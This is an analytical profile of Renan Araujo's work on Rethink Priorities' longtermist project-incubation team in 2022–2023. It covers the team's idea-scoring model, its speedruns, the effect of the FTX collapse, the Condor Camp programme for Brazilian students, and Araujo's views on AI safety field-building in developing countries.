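# Renan Araujo and Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team, 2022–2023

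## The team's purpose and Araujo's place in it

Renan Araujo is a Brazilian lawyer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). From February 2022 he worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, on a small team that looked for projects to reduce the risk of human extinction, compared them, and tried to get the best ones started. The organisation called it the General Longtermism team until spring 2023 and the Existential Security team after that. Linch Zhang led it first, then Ben Snodin. Araujo was one of its researchers, and his colleagues wrote most of what the team published.

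Rethink Priorities belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many people in the movement hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, this usually leads to a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. If the future could hold a very large number of lives, losing it would be among the worst possible outcomes, and even a small reduction in that risk looks worth funding.

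### A research organisation that wanted to start things

Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment, with $12,500 of their own money, after their first funding request failed. It grew quickly, from a budget of $2.1 million in 2021 to spending of about $7.5 million in 2022, when it had 58 permanent staff, 32 of them new (Rethink Priorities, 2022). Longtermism and animal welfare each took 36% of the working time spent on research areas.

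For most of its history the organisation had tried to do good by advising grantmakers and charities. By 2022 its leaders thought that funders in some promising areas had nobody to give money to, and that research was often not what was in short supply. In Rethink Priorities' *5 years of RP*, from July 2023, they admitted that in the early years they had relied too much on producing research and hoping it would matter just by existing.

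The General Longtermism team fits that change of mind, but Rethink Priorities also set it up "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund", according to the 2022 report. The Future Fund was a new longtermist grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The team was in the Longtermism department with the AI Governance and Strategy team, and had seven people to the other team's 12 by November 2022. The department grew from three people to 19 over the year, counting fellows and contractors. In the strategy that Rethink Priorities (2023) published that May, Snodin wrote that the team was created in early 2022 and that its remit was much broader than the rest of the organisation's. Its work did not have to result in research. That freedom matters for Araujo, whose main project in 2022 was Condor Camp, a programme for talented Brazilian students.

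### The 2022 plan and what became of it

In a review of the year for Rethink Priorities in December 2022, Zhang described the team's plan and how far the team had strayed from it. The first aim was to help people create longtermist megaprojects faster and better. Megaprojects here are those with a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The second aim was to clarify which "intermediate goals" people should pursue to make the long-run future go well.

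The team planned to imagine the megaprojects or other goals that the world might want to achieve in five to twenty years, and then ask what somebody could do now to bring them about. The answer might be a grant to recommend, more research, or a small organisation that could grow into a megaproject. The team also planned to find people who might do well in longtermist work and help them find out whether it suited them.

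Day to day, this came down to three ways of working:

- The main one was project-first. The team would pick ideas that looked good on the assumption that an ideal founder existed, study their feasibility until about five to ten remained, and only then go looking for founders.
- The founder-first approach began with strong founders whom the team already knew and matched them to promising projects.
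- A third line of work gave operational help to organisations that other people had already created. Zhang pressed Rethink Priorities to set up a separate Special Projects team for this, and credited colleagues with actually building it.

By December Zhang thought this description was out of date. He wrote that the team's first focus had really been "somewhat scalable entrepreneurial longtermist projects", and its second had been whatever projects and research questions looked especially valuable as they came up. He said the team had drifted towards smaller projects because it had found it much easier to identify small projects that seemed cost-effective than large ones, and because some members preferred small projects. People outside the team had also disliked the "megaproject" label.

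Zhang said that the drift began before FTX collapsed and independently of it. He was writing a month after the collapse, when it was convenient to have already moved on, but the work of that year mostly supports his claim. Condor Camp ran its first workshop in the summer, for 13 students. Snodin spent most of April to September on Pathfinder, a new careers service for mid-career professionals. Both projects were far smaller than the scale of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

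### Staff and money

Zhang named eight people who worked on the team during 2022:

| Person | Title in Zhang's review | Time on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Linch Zhang | Research Manager | From January 2022 (at Rethink Priorities since October 2020) |
| Renan Araujo | Researcher | From February 2022 |
| Ben Snodin | Senior Researcher | From February 2022 |
| Max Räuker | Research Fellow | February to May 2022 |
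| Marie Buhl | Research Assistant | From August 2022 |
| Emma Williamson | Research Fellow | From September 2022 |
| Jam Kraprayoon | Research Fellow | From September 2022 |
| Joe O'Brien | Research Fellow | From September 2022 |

For about three months in the middle of the year, the named staff were Zhang, Araujo and Snodin, and Snodin was mostly busy with Pathfinder. The team didn't reach seven people until September, two months before its main prospective funder disappeared. Three of the seven were on temporary fellowships.

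From January to the end of November, the team did about 54.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) months of research, or roughly five full-time people's work on average. It spent about $721,000: $542,000 on direct costs (mostly pay) and $179,000 on its share of the organisation's overheads. That is roughly $13,200 per FTE-month, or a little under $160,000 per FTE-year. The total is about a tenth of what Rethink Priorities expected to spend in 2022.

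The eight people's time adds up to only about 48 months, even if each worked full time from the first day of the month they joined, so some of the 54.5 months must have come from people or hours that Zhang did not list. He also did not divide the money between projects. Araujo can have contributed ten months at most, a bit under a fifth of the total.

### Araujo's career and his job titles

Araujo came to this work from criminal justice. He earned a law degree at the Federal University of Pernambuco, in Brazil's north-east, and a master's in criminal justice policy at the London School of Economics. In *About Me*, the introduction on his personal site, he also mentioned a job in a criminal court and a nonprofit he led that advised people in prison. His publications from that period include a 2019 article, written with two co-authors, on the imprisonment of LGBTQI+ people in Brazil. In *Renan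 Araujo*, a profile on a site for researchers of urban violence, he listed it beside work on drug trials in the Czech Republic.

His first longtermist job was a predoctoral fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI. There he studied how constitutions protect future generations, what research is needed on space governance, and whether the law of extortion could help reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). He joined Zhang's team in February 2022.

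Araujo's title on that team is hard to establish because the sources differ. In his profile on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), *Renan Araujo*, he called himself a research manager in the General Longtermism team, whose main focus was how to prioritise among megaprojects and put them into practice. The profile's next sentence is dated "Nov 22". In mid-December, Zhang twice called him a researcher. After the team changed its name in 2023, Rethink Priorities' page *Existential Security Incubation* listed both Araujo and Snodin as research managers, and Zhang as a senior researcher.

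The most likely explanation is that Araujo was promoted around the turn of the year. He still used the old team name in his profile, which suggests that he wrote the line before or around the renaming in spring 2023. Alternatively, the promotion may have come earlier, and Zhang kept using the title Araujo had when he joined. None of these sources dates the change or names anyone Araujo managed. The title is weak evidence that he managed anyone, because in July 2023 the organisation described the team as having "significant unused management capacity" and too little money to hire.

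Snodin still counted Araujo among the team's staff in June 2023. Araujo later moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that grew out of the neighbouring AI Governance and Strategy team, but his biographies do not give the month. Rethink Priorities' *Our Team*, a later, undated staff page, lists neither Araujo nor an existential security team. On 5 June 2025 he gave a talk at Oxford as a member of IAPS, according to the University of Oxford's *Renan Araujo* listing.

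At IAPS, Araujo was first a research manager and is now Director of Programs. According to his staff page, IAPS's *Renan Araujo*, he leads the institute's research on international AI governance and its AI Policy Fellowship. IAPS announced his promotion in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. The post is undated but sits between the institute's pieces on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and its review of 2025, so it most likely dates from the second half of 2025.

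### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was effective altruism's best-known advocate and one of its biggest donors. The sums were large enough to change what people in the movement thought was worth planning. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, reported that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits counted $190 million in donations, and that the Future Fund hoped to give away up to $1 billion in 2022 alone. Even $1 billion would have covered only five megaprojects for a year at $200 million each.

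In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars, and on 11 November the company filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the night before. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Zhang had been one of the fund's regranters, people who recommended grants on its behalf, and had put forward 16 grants to ten people and groups. He now described the moral and legal status of those grants as very uncertain.

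The team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023, and Wildeford, Davis and colleagues wrote in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that they planned no layoffs or pay cuts. They had always treated cryptocurrency pledges as less reliable than other money, and in August they had rehearsed the loss of FTX funding. But they mostly paused hiring for three teams, including General Longtermism, because those teams had built their strategies partly on FTX money, including money for other organisations in the movement. The loss of that wider funding hurt General Longtermism most, because the team existed to propose very expensive projects and it was no longer clear who would pay for them.

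Zhang guessed that the total money available to effective altruism had "roughly halved twice" since the start of 2022. The guess covers the drop in technology shares as well as the loss of FTX. Those shares mattered because Dustin Moskovitz, another of the movement's main funders, co-founded Facebook. Zhang said he had not worked the figure out rigorously, and it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

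He still concluded that megaprojects should be a lower priority, except perhaps for a few of the strongest, and that research into them should be too. Shelters for surviving a global catastrophe are an example. Zhang had been keen on them for years, but he now thought that building them in full fell below the bar for funding, partly for lack of money and partly because he expected advanced AI relatively soon.

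### A new leader and a new name

The team spent most of the winter deciding what to do instead. In December Zhang saw two leading options: continue researching new longtermist projects, with more attention to small and cost-effective ones, or merge into the AI Governance and Strategy team. Snodin reported that after about three months of looking at alternatives, every team member, presumably including Araujo, still ranked the first option highest. He said the team dropped its focus on megaprojects because of the funding situation after FTX, though he agreed with Zhang that most of the team's favourite ideas had never really been "mega".

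Zhang stepped down as manager and moved to his own research on longtermist strategy. Snodin, who had come to Rethink Priorities from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took over. In a comment under the strategy, Zhang explained that he had never really wanted the job. He had taken it because he thought the movement was short of managers and believed in what the new team could do, but he was not an unusually good fit and it had not made him happy. Health problems and other personal matters had since reduced the time he could give.

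Snodin announced the new name, the Existential Security team, in the same document on 8 May 2023, calling it slightly more descriptive than the old one. His plan was mainly to help founders launch new organisations. The planned staff were Snodin, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Araujo. Araujo had other work to finish and joined in mid-May.

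## How the team chose which ideas to pursue

Under both Zhang and Snodin, the team had far more project ideas than it could study. In 2022 and again in 2023, it collected hundreds of ideas, scored them quickly, and researched only those that scored near the top. Araujo helped build the first scoring model and was one of its two main scorers.

### The 2022 scoring model

In Rethink Priorities' review of 2022, Zhang described the procedure as a series of steps, but warned that the real process had been messier. The team first gathered a few hundred ideas from existing lists, conversations with experts and its own members. It then removed duplicates and ideas that were vague, incoherent, clearly low in impact or unable to grow much, which left slightly more than 100.

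Next came a weighted factor model, a scoring table in which each idea gets a rating on several criteria and fixed weights combine the ratings into one number. The team used five criteria:

- impact, meaning how far the project could reduce existential risk at scale
- tractability, or how feasible the project looked
- downside risk, the harm it might do
- cost
- the team's comparative advantage, or how well placed it was to help.

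Buhl and Araujo did most of the scoring, and did it quickly. The team then grouped the ideas by their average rank and by how much the scorers' ranks varied, according to Rethink Priorities' 2023 strategy. It looked further into ideas that ranked high, ideas on which the scorers disagreed, and a few that seemed interesting for other reasons. Disagreement is a sensible reason to look again, because if one scorer ranks an idea near the top and another near the bottom, at least one of them is probably missing something. A few hours of reading may resolve the disagreement.

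Zhang wrote that the model had been hard to do well. He led the first attempt, then Max Räuker and Araujo took over, and Buhl and Araujo finished the model. Zhang credited Buhl with leading the process in its final form. Nobody has published Araujo's scores or said which parts of the design were his.

By December Zhang thought the model was almost good enough to show to outsiders, but the loss of FTX money had made it less useful to them. He still expected to publish some version early in 2023. The team released a rough list of ideas, with titles and some links, but not the weights or scores.

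In an invented example of such a model, the team rates two ideas from 0 to 10. Higher scores are always better, so a high cost score means an idea is cheap and a high downside score means it is safe.

| Criterion | Idea A | Idea B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tractability | 6 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 4 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Downside risk | 5 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
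| Comparative advantage | 7 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the first set of weights, A gets 3.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.75 + 0.7 = 6.45 and B gets 6.60, so B wins. The second set moves 0.1 from tractability to impact, which gives A 6.65 and B 6.30, so A wins even though nobody has learned anything new about either idea.

The ratings can also change which idea ranks first. With the first weights, one more point of impact for A adds 0.4 to its total, more than twice the gap between the two ideas. Two scorers who differ by one point on A's impact would therefore disagree about which idea is better. A weighted sum also lets a strength offset a flaw, so an idea with a serious chance of doing harm can still rank well if its impact score is high enough. A team using this kind of model needs to re-examine whatever ranks highest.

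### Speedruns

The team's second look at an idea was a "speedrun", an initial study of about 10 to 15 hours. A researcher worked out what the project would involve, then roughly estimated its cost-effectiveness, its risks, and how much a new organisation would add to existing work. In Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, Buhl explained that the team wanted an okay sense of several projects rather than a good sense of a few. An idea was more likely to get a speedrun if it scored highly in the model, if a researcher was interested in it, if the team knew of no existing work on it, or if it was relevant to an urgent internal decision.

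Buhl, Räuker, Emma Williamson, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien wrote the speedruns. All five were junior, in their first couple of months on the team, and had no expertise in the areas they studied. This was partly deliberate, since the team also wanted to train them. Araujo gave feedback, but Zhang did not list him among the writers.

The team had planned more than 20 speedruns and had done 13 when FTX collapsed. It chose three to publish because they had not grown into larger projects and were already close to readable. They covered prizes for AI alignment, better protective equipment for pandemics, and scaling up food production in a nuclear winter. Buhl warned readers not to take these for the three best ideas.

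A reader of Zhang's review pointed out that outsiders would get a skewed sample if the team never revealed the topics it found unpromising. Zhang replied that the team would probably share topics by default, and Buhl later published an overview of them. Apart from the prizes, the AI topics were an auditing organisation, a whistleblowing organisation, an ethics organisation, a hub for technical safety or governance research, and a quick ranking of every AI idea on the team's list.

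The team kept its speedruns on auditing and whistleblowing private for strategic or confidentiality reasons. It held back the other three because they would have taken too long to prepare, a category that included problems such as potentially dangerous information, claims that readers could easily misunderstand, and work at an unusually early stage. Keeping a speedrun private did not necessarily mean rejecting the idea. Zhang's review mentions whistleblowing among the subjects that the junior staff studied further.

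### The case for an alignment prize

O'Brien spent two working days on a speedrun about prizes for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The prizes, modeled on the Millennium Prizes for seven famous problems in mathematics, would offer tens of millions of dollars or more to whoever solved an important open problem in the field. Holden Karnofsky, a leading longtermist grantmaker, had tentatively expressed interest in spending about $1 billion on something like this.

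In the text Rethink Priorities published, O'Brien tried to estimate how many hours of research such a prize would attract. O'Brien started with the work already done on AI safety, technical and otherwise, which came to about 1,560 person-years since 2000, or 3.1 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. To gauge how much work a big prize can attract, O'Brien took an estimate of one million hours spent on one Millennium problem, P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven to get seven million hours over about 20 years.

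O'Brien then guessed that a reasonably well-run alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, which would add about 5% to all the AI safety research ever done. With a 5% chance, it might do ten times better and attract 1.75 million hours. The cost per hour depends on the size of the prize, and on whether a smaller one would attract as many people:

| Outcome | $1 billion prize | $100 million prize, same hours | $100 million prize, 80% of the hours |
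|---|---|---|---|
| Median success | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
| 95th-percentile success | $570 | $57 | $71 |

O'Brien called the first figure "rather extortionate". By comparison, the team's own spending in 2022 works out at about $80 an hour. A prize costs that little an hour only in the best case, and only if the sponsor can offer a tenth of the money without losing many entrants. O'Brien also worried that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the funds.

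O'Brien's text contains two replies to this. First, the best few per cent of researchers probably produce most of the valuable insights, and a prize might reach brilliant people who would never apply for a job in AI safety. Second, if a question really is worth a billion dollars to answer, an answer is worth the price however many hours it took. The table also assumes that somebody wins. If nobody did, the sponsor would keep most of the money, but O'Brien expected the field's reputation to suffer.

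The seven million hours is the weakest number in the calculation. O'Brien found no original source for the estimate of hours spent on P versus NP, and because that problem is among the best known of the seven, multiplying its hours by seven probably gives too high a total. Oliver Zhang, whom O'Brien consulted, objected that the Millennium Prizes draw on a prestige among mathematicians that an alignment prize would not have. O'Brien accepted this and became slightly less keen, but did not redo the figures. He suggested that existing prizes in alignment or machine learning would make a better baseline.

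The verdict on the project was "mildly excited", and only if somebody did it especially well. The organisers would need a question that outsiders could make progress on, a way of judging answers that entrants trusted, and something besides cash to attract entrants. A poor question could lead talented people to make AI more powerful rather than safer. Nobody had a good question yet. Finding one would require comparing alignment research agendas, and Karnofsky guessed that between zero and five people were doing that. O'Brien therefore suggested starting with the comparison, perhaps with a small team.

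This seems a fair result for 16 hours. The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. O'Brien came to think that the prize should be $10 million to $100 million rather than $1 billion, and the team's 2023 list still proposed prizes, but of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

In the version of her protective equipment speedrun that Rethink Priorities published in February 2023, Buhl gave the idea about a 60% chance of belonging in the top 20 on the team's list, leaving aside whether the team was suited to it. Her rough model estimated that cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $27 million, with a 70% range from $1.8 million to $260 million, but she gave the model little weight. She still advised against starting a new organisation, because other groups were already working in the area and knew more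 about biosecurity. The team needed a criterion for its own comparative advantage because of cases like this, where a project is promising but somebody else should do it.

### The 2023 round

The team started again in spring 2023. On 28 March, Buhl (2023) asked the public for ideas for new organisations or infrastructure in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?*, with the aim of starting two or three that year. Unusual suggestions from readers included a televised contest in which teams of "survivors" would rebuild technology from a manual to test whether it worked, and a project to replace the barbed wire that injures animals in Central America.

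*Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Buhl and Kraprayoon, 21 June 2023) lists the twenty ideas that the team was willing to recommend in public. The selection started from about 300 ideas, roughly 80% of which came from outside the team.

Three researchers first rated the ideas on a new version of the weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each idea. If each of them rated all 300, this took about 30 hours in total. One or two trusted people in each field then looked over the top ideas and marked those that seemed especially good or bad. A researcher spent about half an hour assessing each of the top 30 on the same criteria, and a colleague checked the reasoning. Finally, one person removed the sensitive projects and drafted a top five for the others to review. The whole process took about 100 hours.

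Rethink Priorities did not name the three scorers, but Snodin, Buhl and Kraprayoon are the most likely candidates because Snodin had planned to have a ranking by the end of April, before Araujo joined the new work. Buhl wrote most of the published text, and Kraprayoon wrote about half of the project descriptions. They thanked Araujo for feedback on the post and throughout the research. He probably had a smaller part in choosing ideas in 2023 than in 2022.

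The team explained in the comments that, in the new model, it rated impact on the assumption that the founders did an excellent job, at about the 90th percentile, because it expected most of the good to come from a few great successes. It considered downside risk separately. The team also admitted that the impact score was "basically just a guess". When a reader asked why the team had not published the scores, Buhl answered that people would put too much trust in a ranked list from a well-respected organisation, however many caveats came with it.

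The team's five tentative favourites were:

- directing top security specialists to the leading AI labs, so that nobody could steal powerful models
- helping AI labs agree on safety standards, to ease the competitive pressure to release models too early
- bringing more people into AI policy, especially in the United States
- helping researchers who make AI more capable to move into safety research
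- finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics, such as far-UVC lamps, which disrupt the spread of germs through indoor air.

Four of the five are about AI. Of the full list of twenty, 11 concern AI alone, five concern biological risks, one covers both, and three would support research and grantmaking. The list leans towards AI partly because the team's researchers thought, on average, that AI accounted for a large majority of total existential risk, and projects scored higher in the model for reducing that risk. The team's contacts also supplied more ideas about AI, so about 40% of the original 300 were about AI and 15% about biological risks.

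The scorers raised the share of AI ideas from about 40% to at least 55%, but the pool they started with already leaned toward AI. Nine days before the list came out, the team had decided to help launch only AI projects for the rest of 2023, partly because it judged that most of its best ideas so far were about AI. Some AI projects also looked more feasible by then, and a narrower scope would let the team build expertise. The ranking alone was weak support for that decision, because a team with different contacts and a different view of the risks would probably have got a different ranking from the same method.

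### How well the method worked

Buhl and Kraprayoon estimated a 40% chance that the team would drop each idea on the list after 5 to 10 more hours of study. They based this roughly on what had happened in late 2022. At that rate, the team would drop eight of the twenty ideas. If the chances were independent, the chance of keeping all five favourites would be only about 8%.

That failure rate would be high for a list of recommendations, but the team used the list to decide what to study next, and for that purpose it is tolerable. It is harder to judge how often the team rejected good ideas. The team expected that it had rejected some very good ones, but every topic that got a speedrun in 2022 had scored fairly high in the model. As far as the published work shows, nobody properly studied a few low-scoring ideas to see how often the model was wrong about them.

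The list also became outdated quickly. After the leading labs set up the Frontier Model Forum, their own body for work on AI safety, a team member conceded in the comments that coordination between labs had probably become a less promising project for outsiders.

Snodin, who now publishes as Benedict Bruckamp, was more critical by the end of the year. By then the team had seriously considered 19 of its 300 ideas and taken four as far as a search for founders. In his reflections on the team's work, dated 19 December 2023, he wrote that the weighted factor model no longer seemed the best choice. He would rather have put the effort into really understanding what the central people in AI safety thought. Another option was to build deep knowledge and contacts in one field, such as American AI policy, before looking for projects.

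He called these low-confidence views. When a reader asked for his reasons, he recalled that the scores had not differed much from the team's first intuitions, and that the scorers had understood little about what each project involved. The scorers' lack of understanding is the more serious problem, because weighting uninformed guesses carefully does not make them informed. Snodin gave some evidence of this problem. At least once, the team had investigated an area, thought it had found a gap, and then been surprised by how many people were already working there.

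In 2023 the team consulted experts, including the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave and the biosecurity researcher Greg Lewis. But it asked them only about ideas that had already passed the two-minute scoring, so they had less chance to catch a good idea that the scorers had misunderstood. Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), which researches ideas for new charities and trains people to found them, relied less on any one method when it studied biosecurity, where data are also poor. It looked for ideas supported by several kinds of evidence, including expert opinion, case studies, forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates. This approach is slower, but a single bad guess has less effect on which ideas are chosen.

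Still, the team needed some way to get from 300 ideas to 30, and the model took little time to use. Giving every idea a 15-hour speedrun would have taken 4,500 hours, or more than two person-years. All of Rethink Priorities' work on launching AI projects from April to December 2023 came to about 2.5 person-years. Asking experts instead would have let the opinions of a small community directly shape the choice of projects, and the team was already drawing most of its ideas from people it knew. Separate scores at least let colleagues see where they disagreed, and whether it was about a project's value or their own fitness to run it. The model was a reasonable tool for deciding what to read about first. Snodin's criticism applies most strongly to the next step, in which people who were new to a field spent half an hour on an idea and judged it by the same criteria again.

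## What Araujo ran and wrote himself

Araujo's main job in 2022 was Condor Camp, not scoring ideas. He co-founded the camp and ran it from inside Rethink Priorities. It looked for exceptionally talented Brazilian university students, taught them about longtermist problems, and tried to get some of them to work on those problems.

Araujo seems to have had something like Condor Camp in mind for a while. In undated comments from an older account on the EA Forum, he complained that the movement's main recruiting body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, concentrated on top universities in rich countries, and he proposed an equivalent for countries such as Brazil or India. He suggested a generous national prize for school leavers and new university students, on condition that winners attend a two-week fellowship or even spend a year on one of the movement's projects. He also asked the organisers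 of an eight-week introductory course whether they had considered condensing it into a long weekend. Condor Camp included the search for talent and the short, intense course, but not the prize.

### The first camp

The pilot took place in Cusco, Peru, with 13 students. Zhang's review of 2022 calls it a 10-day workshop but dates it from 29 July to 3 August, which is six days. Rethink Priorities' announcement of its Special Projects team dates it from late July to early August, which fits either length. The next two camps lasted six or seven days, so six is plausible, but 3 August could just as easily be a mistake for 7 August, which would make it 10 days.

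The programme introduced students to effective altruism through discussions of AI safety, pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare. Zhang reported that by December participants had founded Brazil's first EA university group, at the University of São Paulo, and the country's first university group on AI safety, whose members had started beginner-level research. Some participants had also reached the final round of applications for other opportunities in the movement.

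That is a lot for 13 students in about four months, but the account comes from the team that ran the camp. Zhang, who was Araujo's manager, credited the camp with causing these activities, although there was no comparison group and the organisers had deliberately picked students who were likely to start things.

Over the following months, Araujo kept in touch with the students and gathered lessons for other training projects. He planned hackathons, the first online introduction to EA in Portuguese, and a second camp. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, he was still looking for money for them.

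### The grants and the turn to AI

Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main channel for Dustin Moskovitz's donations. It later recommended a second grant of $652,465, which its page dates to 2024 without giving a month. Good Ventures (2024), the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the same sum. The two grants total $953,662, more than the whole General Longtermism team spent in the first 11 months of 2022.

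Condor Camp was also moving out of Rethink Priorities. The organisation had listed it among its own incubated projects in 2022, but for 2023 counted it as a fiscally sponsored project, meaning that people outside the organisation led it and paid a fee for help with finances and operations. The camp now had its own Brazilian nonprofit, the Condor Initiative.

The second camp ran in Oxford from 24 to 30 July 2023. Toranzo reported in *Aluna do Insper é escolhida para participar de curso em Oxford* that 35 students first took a week-long online course and that 17 of them won places in Oxford. The subject was now AI as an existential risk. The third camp, held in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February, most likely in 2024, was also about AI safety. It had 17 places for Brazilians, and according to FGV's *Condor Camp*, seven of them went to students from the university's School of Applied Mathematics.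 Two participants from earlier camps helped run it. The Condor Initiative also offered a 10-day bootcamp in Brazil with ML4Good, which trains people in machine learning for AI safety.

Araujo's own descriptions of Condor Camp changed in the same way. In a forum comment from his time on the team, he called it a project for longtermist movement building in Brazil. On his personal site, he later described it as a nonprofit that gives talented Brazilians the skills and connections to work on AI governance.

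### What became of the students

The Condor Initiative later published its results on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations. It had surveyed the second camp's students after 12 months and the third camp's after six, and 70% replied. It said that 4% of participants were in AI safety positions, 23% had done some research in the field, 25% were building AI safety communities, and 32% had shifted towards a career in the field.

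The three camps had about 47 Brazilian places, so 4% is probably two people, or probably one if the percentage covers only survey respondents.

The initiative put more weight on the 82% of participants at the latest camp who thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar things without it. People who remember a camp fondly and answer its organisers' questions are poor judges of that. The organisers could instead have compared the 17 students on the 2023 online course who went to Oxford with the 18 who did not. Because they had chosen the stronger students, this would have made the camp look somewhat more effective than it was, but it would still have been more informative than asking people to imagine what they would otherwise have done. The results on Manifund include no such comparison.

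In November 2024 the initiative ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa. Araujo seems to have been only an adviser by then, and Carmen Csilla Medina, a director at the initiative, reported the results. Six participants founded AI safety groups at two universities, and two worked on evaluations for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The reported cost was $61,004, although the items listed add up to about $66,400, which puts the cost per participant between $2,500 and $2,800. The list doesn't include salaries for the initiative's permanent staff. During the camp, the number of participants who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten.

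A Brazilian researcher who surveyed AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 found that Condor Camp had wound down, but Araujo's IAPS biography still lists him as a co-founder and adviser of the Condor Initiative. The nonprofit may still exist without the camps, or the biography may be out of date.

### Araujo's argument about developing countries

Araujo made his main public argument from these years in *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC*, posted on the EA Forum on 23 June 2023. Field-building means bringing people into a field and training them. LMIC stands for low- and middle-income countries, and Araujo used the term for developing countries with practically no AI safety community. He wrote in a personal capacity and described the post as a rough first draft. He drew on a year of Condor Camp and on conversations with dozens of people running projects in other countries, many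 of whom were promoting EA in general rather than AI safety.

His main claim was that the right strategy had changed twice in a year, because money, reputation and risk had all changed.

Until November 2022, in what Araujo called the growth phase, funders would pay for experiments, and many projects in low- and middle-income countries counted as experiments. Talking about dangerous AI made people seem odd, but this mattered little because most of these countries had no obvious way to take part in the field. The longtermist pitch was a harder problem, because it is awkward to ask people in a country with urgent poverty to care about distant generations. Araujo admitted that he had sometimes presented AI safety to Brazilians as one item among more familiar causes. He thought it worked better to explain how an unlikely disaster would affect ordinary concerns, as COVID had disrupted schools,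 hospitals and economic growth.

The crisis phase ran from the collapse of FTX to March 2023. Even funders with no link to FTX became slower and more careful, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment further damaged the movement's reputation. Araujo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. He wrote two memos urging caution. One, for EA Brazil, was about the challenges of building longtermism in Brazil. The other, for the Summit on Existential Security, argued for slowing AI safety field-building worldwide.

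The most useful part of his account of the crisis is about personal finances. He wrote that organisers in LMICs more often help pay their families' bills, and that many young people there feel they will get few chances at a career. Some projects received their grants after a few months, but by then the people who were meant to run them had moved on. A funder who means only to postpone a project may therefore end it. The rise in funding worries at the South African camp is consistent with his account, though it involves only a handful of people.

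Araujo dated the mainstream phase from March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. AI safety became much easier to discuss. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke out about the dangers of AI, even extinction risk made the national news in Brazil. Funding was also returning, mainly because Open Philanthropy had resumed making grants. Araujo said most of the funded projects probably deserved the money. Condor Camp's grant dates from the same month as his post, so he was not a neutral judge.

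He did not think the new attention justified lower standards. Many interest groups were now competing to advise officials, so a minister who had one bad meeting with amateurs could turn to somebody else and stay with them. He also worried about helping to speed up AI. Developing countries often see global safety rules as a luxury that rich countries want them to pay for. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have said this about protecting the Amazon. Officials may listen to an organiser who presents safety as a way to catch up with the leading countries, but that argument may also encourage the AI race.

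He therefore advised newcomers to begin with something small, such as training a few colleagues, and not to advertise it much. They should ask experienced people for criticism early, though he thought this might feel riskier in cultures where it is less common. They should consider approaching senior decision-makers only once they had a track record and good feedback. He thought starting with policy research or lobbying was usually a mistake.

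### How well the advice holds up

Araujo was fairly confident about the three phases and less confident about the advice. Most of the evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledged. The warning about AI capabilities, for example, is based partly on a few people who found the safety arguments convincing, left an LMIC to train abroad, and ended up helping AI labs build more powerful systems. It is also based on at least three conversations at a recent conference with people who wanted to make AI apps.

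These stories don't show how common the problem is, but they matter because the successes are also few. If a programme with about 47 alumni has put two of them into safety jobs, one or two others who go into capabilities work could undo much of the benefit. The Condor Initiative did not count such people in the results it published on Manifund.

Araujo also gave reasons why he might be wrong. Organisers might need to move faster and accept lower standards, because public interest in AI could fade and the first groups to arrive may shape the debate. Or they might need to pause, because field-building may do more to advance AI than to make it safe. He added that the most talented students would probably find international opportunities anyway. That last point is a problem for Condor Camp, which selected heavily for talent and filled seven of its 17 places in Mexico City with scholarship holders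 from one school.

One reader objected that there was less reason to worry about accidentally advancing AI, because in some ways the secret was already out. Araujo agreed that people should worry less than before, but not that they should stop worrying. The dangers he then named were sending people into ineffective work and damaging the field's reputation, not speeding up AI. He was right to concede most of the point, because a student group in São Paulo was never likely to change the pace of the leading labs. His advice to start small holds without that worry, because it depends mainly on reputation and on how little most newcomers know.

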